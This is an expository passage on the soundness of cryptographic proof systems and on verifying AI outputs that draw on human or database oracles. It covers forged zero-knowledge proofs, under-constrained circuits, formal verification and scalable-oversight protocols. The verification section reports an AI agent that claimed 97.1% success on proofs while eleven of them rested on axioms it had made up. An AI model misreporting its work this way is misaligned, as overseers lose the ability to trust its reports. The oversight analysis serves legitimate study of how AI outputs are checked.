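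The Fiat-Shamir transformation largely restores transferability. *Deniable Knowledge* observes that such a proof contains no information about who verified it, so anybody can be the verifier. The same technique helps against the dishonest author of a primality test. Suppose the author has to compute 64 test numbers from a hash of n. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, each composite n passes with a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, and even an author who tries 2⁶⁰ composites has less than a 2⁻⁶⁸ chance of finding one that passes. Readers can check everything without trusting the author's account of where the numbers came from, but they have to assume that the hash function behaves like a random oracle and that the author's computing power is limited.

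### Soundness and Goodhart's law

A soundness theorem seems like the ideal remedy for Goodhart's law, because even a cheating prover who knows the verifier's whole procedure cannot raise the chance of a false statement being accepted above the theorem's bound, however much effort or intelligence it applies. In an argument, the bound holds only against provers limited to the amount of computation that the hardness assumption allows.

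Random questions alone would not achieve this. Aaronson reports that Shieber regards the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as an early interactive protocol. The judge can ask unexpected questions, a program that prints gibberish has a tiny chance of passing, and the result depends on the physical assumption that the machine is not secretly consulting a human. But no theorem limits how well an unintelligent program can do, so developers can optimize a program to pass, as a school can drill pupils for an exam.

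The objection to soundness as a remedy is that it protects only the formal statement. Suppose a forecaster has to prove that they committed to ten correct yes-or-no predictions before the year began. They can commit to all 1,024 possible lists of answers and later open the one that turned out right. The statement is true and the proof is valid, but the forecaster may have no skill. Limiting each person to one commitment would stop this only if the forecaster could not enter under 1,024 names. Similarly, an AI company that had to prove a particular model's score on a public test could not invent the score, but it could train the model on the answers and then prove that it scored 98%.

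A sound proof system at least narrows the problem, because it removes the worry about forged evidence. The statement being proved may still be badly chosen, but people can examine its wording before anyone tries to exploit it. How much this helps depends on the claim. If a customer wants to know what a particular program outputs on a particular input, the formal statement is almost exactly what the customer cares about, and little is left to exploit. If a patient wants to know whether a model gives good medical advice, the hard part is finding a formal statement that would be false if the advice were bad. Until somebody finds one, Goodhart's law applies to whatever statement the company proves instead.

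## How false claims have been accepted in practice

Most known problems come from two of the five premises behind an accepted proof: the assumption behind the soundness theorem, and the match between the formal statement and what people take it to say. Verifiers seldom accept false claims because of an error in the theorem itself. Assumptions have so far failed mainly in theory, but faulty statements have let researchers forge proofs that working verifiers accepted.

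### When a hash function replaces the verifier's coins

The usual security proof for the Fiat-Shamir transformation treats the hash function as a random oracle. In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai constructed an identification protocol that is secure with a live verifier but yields forgeable signatures after the transformation, whichever real hash function the designer picks.

Constructions of this kind use an idea of Boaz Barak's. The designer adds a back door to a sound protocol:

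1. The prover commits to a program.
2. The verifier sends a random 256-bit string r.
3. The verifier accepts any claim at all if the prover can show that the committed program, run on the commitment, outputs r.

The back door is harmless with a live verifier because the prover fixes the program before r exists, so the program outputs r with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. But after the transformation, r is the hash of the commitment, so a cheating prover can commit to the hash function's own program, which outputs r. Switching to another hash function does not help, because the prover can commit to that one instead.

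No sensible designer would include such a back door, so practitioners could treat the result as a warning about artificial protocols. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a much more natural target, the layer-by-layer proof for circuits by Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum, combined with a commitment scheme and the Fiat-Shamir transformation. For any hash function, they could construct a circuit and make the verifier accept a false output for it. The circuit computes the hash function itself, so it can compute the challenges in advance, which would be impossible if the verifier chose them at random. They also described how to turn an ordinary circuit into one that computes the same function but has this weakness.

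Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but does not expect practical attacks from it, because the circumstances are still "highly contrived". That seems right where the circuit is fixed and many people have examined it. It is less reassuring for a service that uses this kind of protocol to prove the output of any program a customer supplies, since the customer may be the one trying to cheat. Designers can block this attack by accepting only circuits that are too simple to compute the hash function.

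### The proximity-gap conjectures

Many SNARKs now in use need no cryptographic assumption except a good hash function. Some are short only because their designers also relied on an unproven conjecture about polynomials. Without the conjecture, the soundness theorem still holds but gives a weaker bound.

In these systems, the prover encodes its data as tables, each listing the values of a low-degree polynomial at n points. If the polynomials have k coefficients, such tables form a Reed–Solomon code of rate k/n. The verifier must check that the prover's tables are close to this code. Testing hundreds of tables separately would take a lot of computation, so the verifier tests one random combination of them. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) explains that this works only if there is a proximity gap, meaning that if any table is far from the code, the combination is too,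 except with a small probability.

The length of the proof depends on the distance this guarantee covers. For a rate of 1/2, mathematicians have proved it for tables with up to about 29% wrong entries. The conjecture extended it to almost 50%, a limit known as capacity. Checking one random entry misses the errors with probability 0.71 if 29% of the entries are wrong, and with probability 0.5 if 50% are wrong. To reduce the probability of missing the errors to 2⁻¹²⁸, the verifier must read 256 entries under the proved bound but only 128 under the conjecture.

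A designer who trusted the conjecture and settled for 128 entries has proved only that the error is at most 2⁻⁶⁴. The Fiat-Shamir transformation lets a cheat test forgeries in private, so 2⁶⁰ attempts might succeed with a probability of up to about 6%. This matters even if nobody knows how to carry out such an attack, because a soundness theorem is meant to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of.

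The strongest form of the conjecture is false. *A Syndrome--Space Approach to Proximity Gaps and Correlated Agreement* (2026) cites positive and negative results from 2025, including a disproof by Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart of versions that reach capacity. Kambiré's *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (2026) expands a sketch by Krachun and Kazanin into a full proof that, for one family of Reed–Solomon codes, the gap fails at a distance of order 1/log n below capacity. For a table with n = 1 million entries, 1/log₂ n is about 5 percentage points, but the actual distance depends on a constant factor. This distance shrinks as tables grow, and much of the range between 29% and 50% remains unsettled. The Ethereum Foundation has offered $1 million in prizes for proving or disproving the remaining conjectures, according to *Locality of Curve-Decoding and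 Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026).

Designers can proceed without the answer. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves the gap up to capacity for a related code that bundles several values into one symbol. *Affine Combiners* keeps the ordinary code but changes how the verifier combines the tables. For tables of n entries over a field with q elements, this lowers the probability that a bad table goes unnoticed in the combination from about n/q to about 1/q, a millionfold reduction when n is a million. The simplest remedy is for the verifier to read more entries, which makes proofs longer.

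### Hardness assumptions and AI-found attacks

The evidence for a hardness assumption is that attacks on it have failed, and AI systems can now try many more attacks. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found an attack. Anthropic made the attack public in July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the attack reduced the number of operations needed to recover a key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. No production system was using HAWK.

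Other assumptions have held up better. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic released four AI-found results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the encryption standard ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. Learning with errors, the assumption behind many SNARGs, is also a lattice problem. Martin (2026) writes in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of the papers describes a new quantum attack on the two standards, but that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems. In early December, Chowdhary (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic* that neither company saw an immediate threat in the weaknesses that turned up while they were testing unreleased models.

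*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that the definition of computational security already covers AI attackers, because it covers every efficient program. But AI can change whether people still have good reason to believe a particular assumption. Twenty-one cryptographers formed a Cryptography Incident Review Group in late November to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them.

### Google's secret quantum circuit

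In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group, with coauthors from UC Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation, announced a far more efficient way to break elliptic-curve cryptography with a quantum computer. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* reports that experts had thought breaking it would take at least 20 times as many logical qubits, the error-corrected units of quantum memory. Google considered the method too dangerous to publish, so it released a zero-knowledge proof that it had a suitable quantum circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer to carry out.

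The proof came from a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a system for proving that a public program ran correctly on a secret input. Google's program was a simulator, and the secret input was the circuit. The security firm Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes what the program did:

1. It read the circuit's list of operations.
2. It ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stopped with an error unless every result was correct. The circuit had to add two points on an elliptic curve, a critical step in the code-breaking algorithm.
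3. It counted the operations, the qubits and the Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. Such gates are hard to build in quantum hardware, so researchers often use their number as a measure of cost.
4. It made upper limits for these counts public.

The tests were numerous enough. A circuit that gave wrong results for 1% of inputs would have a probability below 2⁻¹³⁰ of passing 9,024 independent random tests.

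In April Trail of Bits published a proof of its own, and Google's verifier accepted it. The claimed costs were better than Google's on every count:

| | Google's low-gate circuit | Google's low-qubit circuit | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The last figure is impossible, because a circuit that adds points on an elliptic curve needs such gates. Yet the cryptography had worked, since Google's program really had run on Trail of Bits' input and reported these numbers.

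The fault lay in the program's checks on its secret input. To save computing time, the program did not test whether each entry was a valid operation, and certain malformed entries took effect without adding to the count of Toffoli gates. The forged circuit performed nearly six million of them. The program also allowed operations that erase information, which a quantum computer's reversible gates cannot do. The random tests caught neither problem, because the forged circuit gave the correct sum every time.

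The proof therefore established only that some input makes this program output these numbers. Readers took it to mean that a quantum circuit with these resource requirements exists, but a malformed input can produce the numbers without such a circuit existing. The third premise, that the formal statement means what people think it means, was false in this case.

Google patched the program, and its scientific claim still held. Trail of Bits had shown that such a proof could be forged, but this was no evidence that Google had forged one. Still, a forged proof looked exactly like a genuine one, so until the patch, the proof gave outsiders little reason to believe the claim beyond their trust in Google.

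If Google had published the circuit, any reader could have counted the gates with different software. The zero-knowledge proof ruled out this check, so readers had to rely on one program. Google did publish that program and document it well, and Trail of Bits says it could not have found the flaws otherwise. In its view, zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers, rather than removing the need for it. Bischoff writes that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

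### Counterfeit coins that nobody can count

In many zero-knowledge systems, the formal statement is a list of equations, called constraints, that the prover's secret values must satisfy. Checking a result often takes less work than computing it, so designers let the prover supply intermediate results and write constraints to check them. To divide 17 by 5, for example, the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder, and the constraint is 5 × quotient + remainder = 17. The correct answer is 3 with remainder 2, but 1 with remainder 12 also satisfies the equation, so a second constraint must require the remainder to be less than 5.

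Cryptographers call a system that lacks such a constraint under-constrained. Ordinary use and tests with honest inputs do not reveal the defect, because honest provers supply values that would satisfy the missing constraint anyway.

The cryptocurrency Zcash had a defect for four years that allowed false claims to be accepted. Transactions in its Orchard pool hide the sender, recipient and amount, and each includes a zero-knowledge proof that it follows the rules. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that a missing constraint allowed false inputs to an elliptic-curve multiplication to pass the check. Anyone who knew of the defect could have created unlimited amounts of the currency.

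The flaw was present from the pool's launch in May 2022. In April 2026 Shielded Labs, an organization that supports Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for security flaws. Hornby found this one on 29 May with the help of Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, released the day before. Hornby used the model to write a complete exploit, which produced undetectable counterfeit coins on a private test network. Zcash's developers fixed the flaw within days. When Shielded Labs published the details, the currency's price fell 31% in 24 hours (The Block, *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*, 2026).

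Cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone had already used the flaw. A counterfeit transaction satisfies every constraint in the faulty list, just as an honest one does. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, it shows only that the prover had values that satisfy the list, not whether those values were honest. On a ledger with visible amounts, people could add up all the coins and compare the total with the number issued, but Orchard hides the amounts.

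Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, because it had escaped years of expert scrutiny, Hornby had access to the newest tools, and the developers responded quickly. These are good reasons to think few people could have found it. But a thief who did find it would have kept quiet, and the ledger would look the same as it does now. Wilcox and colleagues also say that users should not have to rely on anyone's assessment.

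Wilcox and colleagues propose to replace the missing evidence with a count of the coins leaving Orchard. All coins would move to a new pool through a "turnstile", which lets out no more coins than went in. If people had paid 1,000 coins into Orchard and its users tried to withdraw 1,100, the turnstile would block the last 100. This limits the damage to the currency as a whole, but it cannot distinguish counterfeit coins from genuine ones. One reader replied that a counterfeiter could withdraw first and leave honest owners with the loss. A small number of counterfeits might also go undetected if they took the place of genuine coins whose owners had lost their keys.

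### A missing check in a shared library

OpenVM, another zkVM, has a library that programs can use to test equations between pairings, which are functions of points on elliptic curves that many SNARKs and digital signatures use. To save work, the library took a value from the prover and checked an equation that contained it. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, found that the library did not check whether the value belonged to the right set of numbers, so a cheating prover could make any equation between pairings appear to hold. A program that verified signatures this way might accept a forged signature, and OpenVM would produce a valid proof that the program had accepted it.

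OpenVM's own proof system was sound, and programs that did not use the library were safe. The developers fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

Such omissions are common. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes an unchecked input in a third zkVM, Miden, that would have let a cheating prover forge signatures and steal funds. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) presents a tool that searches for soundness flaws by running zkVMs on large numbers of generated inputs. The tool found 14 previously unknown flaws in production systems, and the maintainers confirmed and patched all of them.

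### Proving that the statement is right

One response to these failures is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a written specification. It is well suited to catching missing constraints because the proof must cover every case, whereas testing finds an error only if it includes a case that triggers it. Suppose the specification of the division circuit requires the quotient and remainder of ordinary division. Without the constraint on the remainder, no one could complete the proof, because the circuit would accept 1 with remainder 12, which violates the specification.

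Until recently, verification took too much work for most software, but AI systems can now write the proofs. Dahlgren's team used AI agents to build a formal model of the Miden machine and obtained 95 machine-checked proofs about its core library. On a much larger scale, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified key security properties of the software behind the Signal messenger. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. A small program checks the proofs, so people only have to read the specifications and definitions, where an error can make a correct proof worthless.

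*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software written by AI agents, for which a verification tool confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. A routine for deriving keys passed all of them despite having two things in the wrong order, because no condition mentioned the order. After the Zcash flaw, Shielded Labs announced a project to prove that Orchard's circuit has no more undiscovered bugs. A successful proof would rule out any deviation from the specification, but the specification itself could still lack a condition.

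An AI system that writes proofs can be a cheating prover, even if nobody intended it to be. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to fill in 1,178 missing proofs for a widely used cryptographic library. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the conditions for the whole library. A manual audit then found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had made up, and all but one of these were false for some inputs. The checker accepted the proofs because it assumes that axioms are true. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by accepting a proof only if it matches a specification that people have approved.

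Formal verification also covers only the version of the code that was checked. The blockchain network Starknet had commissioned a security audit of its proof system and formally verified some of the circuits, but in June 2026 a routine reorganization of the code introduced a critical flaw. Axiom, the company whose AI auditor found the flaw shortly afterwards, argues for running formal methods and AI audits continuously.

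### AI auditors

AI auditors found the flaws in Starknet and OpenVM, and one helped to find the flaw in Zcash, but they also raise many false alarms. Chaliasos and Pham first scanned OpenVM with general-purpose models, which confidently labelled several findings as critical, but none were exploitable. Their specialized tool took more than nine and a half hours to find the real flaw, and people then had to confirm it. Chaliasos and Pham suspect that the general-purpose models failed because they examined parts of the code separately, and two components that are each secure may be insecure together.

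An auditor can often confirm a suspected flaw in code by running an attack. Hornby's exploit did this by producing counterfeit coins. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because nobody can calculate the chance that the auditor missed a flaw, whereas a soundness theorem gives a number for the chance that a false claim is accepted. Experts had examined Orchard's circuit for four years before its flaw was found, following the release of a new model.

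Published cryptographic security proofs are even harder to audit, because a mistake in an argument doesn't cause a crash or a theft of coins that would expose it. Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, built a system called A0 to audit such proofs. They train it with three documents: a guide to searching for flaws, a list of known flaws for each case, and a guide to grading the system's answers. When the documents do not cover a case, experts decide it and revise the documents. A0 can learn to agree with experts more often this way, but if the experts all make the same mistake, the grading will reward A0 for making it too.

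Rewriting the argument in a formal language avoids this dependence, at least for the individual steps. *ShannonProver* (2026), which presents AI agents for this work, describes how experts formalized a security proof for CMAC, a method for authenticating messages. They found small errors in the pen-and-paper version and one part of the argument that did not work as written. After they repaired that part, the theorem still held, but with a weaker bound than the original proof had claimed.

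## Proofs about computations that consult people, databases or experiments

To check some claims, a verifier has to consult an oracle, such as a human judge or a laboratory experiment. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes long contracts. People want to train the system on verdicts about its work without reading every passage each time. The verifier may query the oracle, but far fewer times than the whole computation does.

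### Why the strongest theorems fail with an oracle

A theorem relativizes if it stays true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. If the oracle is a random function, a machine with polynomial memory can decide some claims about that function that have no interactive proof.

The obstacle is the last step of sum-check, where the verifier evaluates a polynomial at random field elements. Suppose the computation consults a lawyer as its oracle, and the string 011 stands for "Is clause 3 fair?". The verifier then needs the oracle's value at a point such as (41, 7, 90) modulo 97, but no clause corresponds to that point, so the lawyer has nothing to judge. The verifier could try to calculate the value from ordinary answers. For one-bit questions, the simplest polynomial that matches the oracle is (1 − r)·O(0) + r·O(1), which requires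 two answers. For m-bit questions, the calculation requires all 2ᵐ answers, which is more than a billion for m = 30.

The problem disappears if the oracle is a program. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, discuss proofs about computations that themselves call a random oracle. In practice, cryptographers replace that oracle with a particular hash function and write its program into the claim, but nobody can do this for a person the computation consults, such as a lawyer.

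Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has therefore proposed the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Irving restricts the rule to settings where the judge is something like a human. If a formal verifier is available, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, methods that do not relativize still work. The rule gives only a necessary condition, so a protocol can satisfy it and still be useless. One way to satisfy it is debate, which adds a second prover who argues the opposite side.

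### One false answer in 10,000

With a single prover, the difficulty extends beyond sum-check. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for every running time t, some computations that query a random oracle and take about t steps have no argument in which the verifier's number of queries grows more slowly than t. This holds even for interactive arguments that only have to be sound against polynomial-time provers.

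Their proof uses computations whose output depends on every single answer. Suppose a computation asks 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A cheating prover can proceed as follows:

1. It asks the oracle all 10,000 questions.
2. It picks one answer at random and pretends that it was the opposite. This turns an odd total into an even one or the reverse, so the result is now false.
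3. It runs the honest prover's program on the altered answers and sends whatever messages that program produces.

The verifier sees what it would see in an honest proof unless it queries the oracle at the altered place. With 100 queries, the chance of that is at most 1%. A verifier that always accepts honest proofs will therefore accept this false one at least 99% of the time. A hardness assumption does not help, because a cheating prover does little more work than an honest prover. A commitment does not help either, because the prover can commit to the altered list at the start.

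Barbara and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the length of the messages. If the claim is that there is a witness of t bits for which the oracle gives t particular answers, the prover's messages cannot be much shorter than t, even if the verifier may make polynomially many queries. For example, a 100-bit message can take only 2¹⁰⁰ values. A verifier that makes 1,000 queries for each value makes fewer than 2¹¹⁰ queries in total, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible witnesses of 1,000 bits. For nearly all of them, no 100-bit message would lead the verifier to the relevant answers.

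The situation changes if a cheat has to falsify many answers. The table shows the chance that 100 random spot checks among 10,000 answers find nothing wrong:

| False answers needed to change the result | Chance that 100 checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 (1%) | 37% |
| 500 (5%) | 0.6% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 0.003% |

If 5% of a million answers were falsified, 100 random checks would miss every falsified answer only 0.6% of the time, so the verifier's work need not grow with the computation.

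### Robust computations

*How to Avoid Debate* turns this observation into a theorem. It calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The parity computation above is not robust for any useful ε. A majority vote is robust if the margin is large, but not if 5,001 reviewers say yes and 4,999 say no.

The definition also has to cover computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the first of 10,000 questions is which country's law governs a contract, and the answer determines the other questions. If the first answer is wrong and the rest are correct answers to the wrong questions, the definition counts only one error. Such a computation is robust only if its output is correct even with that error.

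The argument for assuming robustness is that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that one mistaken answer could overturn would mean little. Designers can also add redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or taking the majority answer from several people.

The simplest protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* combines spot checks with Kilian's argument:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, builds a hash tree over the record and sends the root.
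2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a record that matches this root and leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries, and the prover opens them.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

Step 2 establishes that the result follows from the recorded answers, and step 4 establishes that most of those answers are genuine. If the result is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false. For ε = 5%, the verifier checks 40 entries and has about a 13% chance of missing all the false ones. Checking 100 entries reduces this chance to the 0.6% in the table.

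This protocol is only computationally sound, because it relies on a hash tree. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives statistically sound versions, which use an interactive proof of proximity with the record as its input. But the verifier must get the few entries it needs from the prover, who might supply a correct answer to a question that did not arise in the computation, so a second proof must show that the questions are the right ones.

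If later questions depend on earlier answers, this second proof itself involves oracle answers, and the protocol works through the computation level by level. At the start, the prover sends a checksum for each level, which singles out one record among those close to the true one. Without the checksums, many slightly different records could pass the test at one level, and the prover could choose among them to suit the verifier's questions at the next.

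The next table compares the protocols, for d levels of questions and a soundness error of 2^(−σ) in the statistical versions. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Type of computation | Soundness | Verifier's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Statistical | σ/ε |
| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers | Statistical | dσ/ε |
| Robust, either kind | Computational | 1/ε |
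| Any computation with a low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 |

Statistical soundness requires more verifier time as well as more queries. For a computation with ℓ oracle calls and depth D, the verifier's running time includes a term of about εℓD. With 10,000 calls and ε = 5%, this term is 500 times the depth. The corresponding term for the hash-based protocol does not grow with the number of calls. A larger ε reduces the number of queries but increases the εℓD term.

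All these protocols need a description of the computation. For the contract, somebody has to write down which questions to ask about each passage and how to combine the answers. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open both what to do about tasks that people do not know how to describe this way and which realistic tasks are robust.

### Oracles that can answer at field points

The last row of the table needs only one query because it makes a strong assumption about the oracle. A low-degree oracle agrees with a low-degree polynomial, and anyone may ask for that polynomial's value at any field element. The protocol then works even for a parity computation:

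1. The prover commits to a polynomial G whose value at i is the i-th question, and to a polynomial F that is supposed to equal O(G(z)) for every z.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation asks the questions in G and reaches the claimed result with the answers in F.
3. The verifier picks a random field element u, and the prover opens G(u) and F(u).
4. The verifier asks the oracle for O(G(u)) and compares the reply with F(u).

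If one answer is false, F and O(G(z)) are different polynomials. With 10,000 questions and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than about a million points. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of picking one of these points at random is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

The hard part is finding an oracle that can answer such questions. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but as with the lawyer, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry. The database's operator would have to offer this calculation as a service, and the verifier would have to trust the result. If the prover did the calculation instead, it could lie. Nobody knows what such a polynomial would be for human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* presents the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

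### Checking without seeing the data

Sometimes the verifier must not see the questions. A company may want to prove to a business partner that its secret molecule passed certain laboratory tests, or a worker may want to prove fitness to work at heights without handing over medical records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge argument can do this for all computations that call an oracle, even if the verifier takes polynomially more time and makes polynomially more queries than the computation itself.

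Their proof can be put in terms of molecules. A table has a row for each of 2ᵐ molecules and a column for each of m tests. Every entry is a random bit, and 0 means a pass. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes every test. The probability that no such molecule exists is about 37%. In that case, a cheating prover picks a molecule at random, invents passing results for it and runs the honest prover's program on them.

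A verifier that never tests the chosen molecule sees the same thing whether or not the molecule passes, so it must accept in both cases or reject in both. To tell the cases apart, it must test that molecule, which requires knowing which one it is. This rules out even a weaker form of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the secret but not all of it. Adding a second prover on the opposite side doesn't help, because one can treat that prover and the judge as a single verifier.

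The proof relies on test results that are independent random bits. Real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, so a private check might still exist for a particular laboratory test. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every oracle.

### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues get around their theorem by changing the oracle. A signed oracle returns each answer with a digital signature on the question-answer pair. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such signatures, but anyone can check them with a public key. Chiesa and Eran Tromer had introduced a random oracle of this kind in 2010.

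The prover runs the computation and keeps the questions, answers and signatures secret. It then gives a zero-knowledge argument that it knows the confidential data and a complete record in which every signature is valid and the computation reaches the claimed result. Checking this record takes no oracle queries, so the claim is an ordinary one in NP, and Kilian-style arguments can prove it with short messages. If the prover convinced the verifier of a false claim, an extractor could recover a record containing a false answer with a valid signature, which the prover must have forged. The construction needs collision-resistant hash functions but not robustness, because even in the parity computation the prover would have to forge a signature to change one answer.

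Using signatures requires trusting the signer. In the molecule example, the laboratory signs its results, so it learns the structure, and everyone must trust it to sign only genuine results and protect its key. For a database, trusted hardware could do the signing. A signature shows where an answer came from, but a physician's signature on an honest mistake is just as valid as one on a correct judgement.

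People also differ from the oracle in the theorem because they do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose a physician would approve a borderline case 10% of the time. A prover who submits it 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one signed approval, and can leave the refusals out of the record. To prevent this, the signer would have to log each answer and repeat the first one whenever the same case is resubmitted.

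### Proofs that grow with the computation

An AI system that works with a user for weeks keeps consulting people and databases, so a proof that covers only a finished computation would come too late. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (November 2026), Goldwasser and Kalai constructed short proofs that the prover updates after each step without revisiting earlier ones. Their constructions assume that the learning with errors problem is hard, and they require no interaction with the verifier.

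Without signatures, their method requires robustness. Since the verifier no longer sends random challenges, a setup procedure chooses the places to check in advance and hides them in a secret key. The prover works with public parameters that do not reveal these places. For ε = 5%, about 1,730 checks reduce the chance of missing a falsification to 2⁻¹²⁸, assuming nobody breaks the cryptography.

Soundness is hard to prove because the key reveals only fragments of the prover's record, and these might not fit together into one run of the computation. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore assign each state of the computation a number, the fewest false answers needed to reach it. This number starts at zero, and only a false answer can raise it, by at most one. If the computation makes Q oracle calls, the number must be at least εQ at a false result. By comparing neighbouring fragments, they show that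 at least a fraction ε of the hidden checks must, on average, hit a false answer.

The intermediate proofs require robustness at every state the prover certifies, which is demanding even for a simple vote. A single false answer can change a running count of yeses from 4,321 to 4,322, so the count is not robust, although the final majority may be. In that case, the guarantee covers only the final result, not the running count.

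The secret key also means that only its holder can check the proof. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that robustness alone is not enough for a proof that anyone can check, if the verifier tosses no coins, makes far fewer queries than the computation and uses public parameters much shorter than the input. Their example is a majority vote. Suppose everyone can work out which 100 of 10,000 answers the verifier will read. If those 100 are yes and the other 9,900 are no, the verifier reads the same answers as in a unanimous yes vote and accepts the false claim that the majority voted yes. The prover cannot change the oracle, but it can choose which vote to make a claim about. Goldwasser and Kalai construct an oracle, fixed in advance, that contains such a vote for enough of the possible public parameters.

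Signed answers remove both restrictions. Anyone can check the proof without querying the oracle, even after the database has gone offline, and the computation need not be robust. If the database changes, each question can include a version number, so that the signature shows which version the answer came from.

### When people make the same mistakes

In all these theorems, a false answer is one that differs from the oracle's answer. If the oracle is a group of reviewers, an accepted proof shows what conclusion their answers would lead to. For that conclusion to be true, the computation must also tolerate the reviewers' errors.

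Reviewers' mistakes and a prover's false answers count toward the same error limit. Suppose a computation gives the correct result as long as no more than 5% of its answers are wrong, and the reviewers are wrong on 3% of the questions. A cheating prover then has to falsify only about another 2%, and 100 spot checks miss that about 13% of the time, compared with 0.6% if the reviewers made no mistakes. If the reviewers are wrong on more than 5%, the result may be false even if the prover is honest, and spot checks won't reveal this because the reviewers give the same wrong answers when asked again.

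As with a second verifier, adding reviewers helps only if they don't share the same mistakes. If five reviewers are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently, their majority is wrong on about 0.9%. But if the same 10% of questions mislead everyone, the majority is wrong on 10%, however many reviewers there are. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry, since Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they check the outputs of more capable models.

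*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that do safety research and learn from human approval. Such training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. Systems that share training data and parameters may also make the same mistakes, so replacing human reviewers with several copies of a model would not make the answers independent.

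An error rate also depends on which questions it is measured on. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that arise once AI systems have learned to argue well. If reviewers are wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions, they get 10,000 wrong, enough to supply every question in a computation of the size considered here. In the contract example, the verifier's procedure determines the questions, but the AI system wrote the passages they are about and could learn to write ones that reviewers misjudge.

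A reader of the UK AISI post asked how anyone could measure the error rate when nobody knows the correct answers. One reply was that a larger team with more time and expertise could recheck a sample. If the team agreed with the reviewers on all of 300 random questions from the computation, a disagreement rate of 1% or more would be unlikely, since it would produce this result less than 5% of the time. But the larger team may share the reviewers' blind spots. Another suggestion was to require tolerance for as many errors as possible without making the system useless. The person who suggested it conceded that this "isn't amazing", and it does not show that the real error rate is below the chosen limit.

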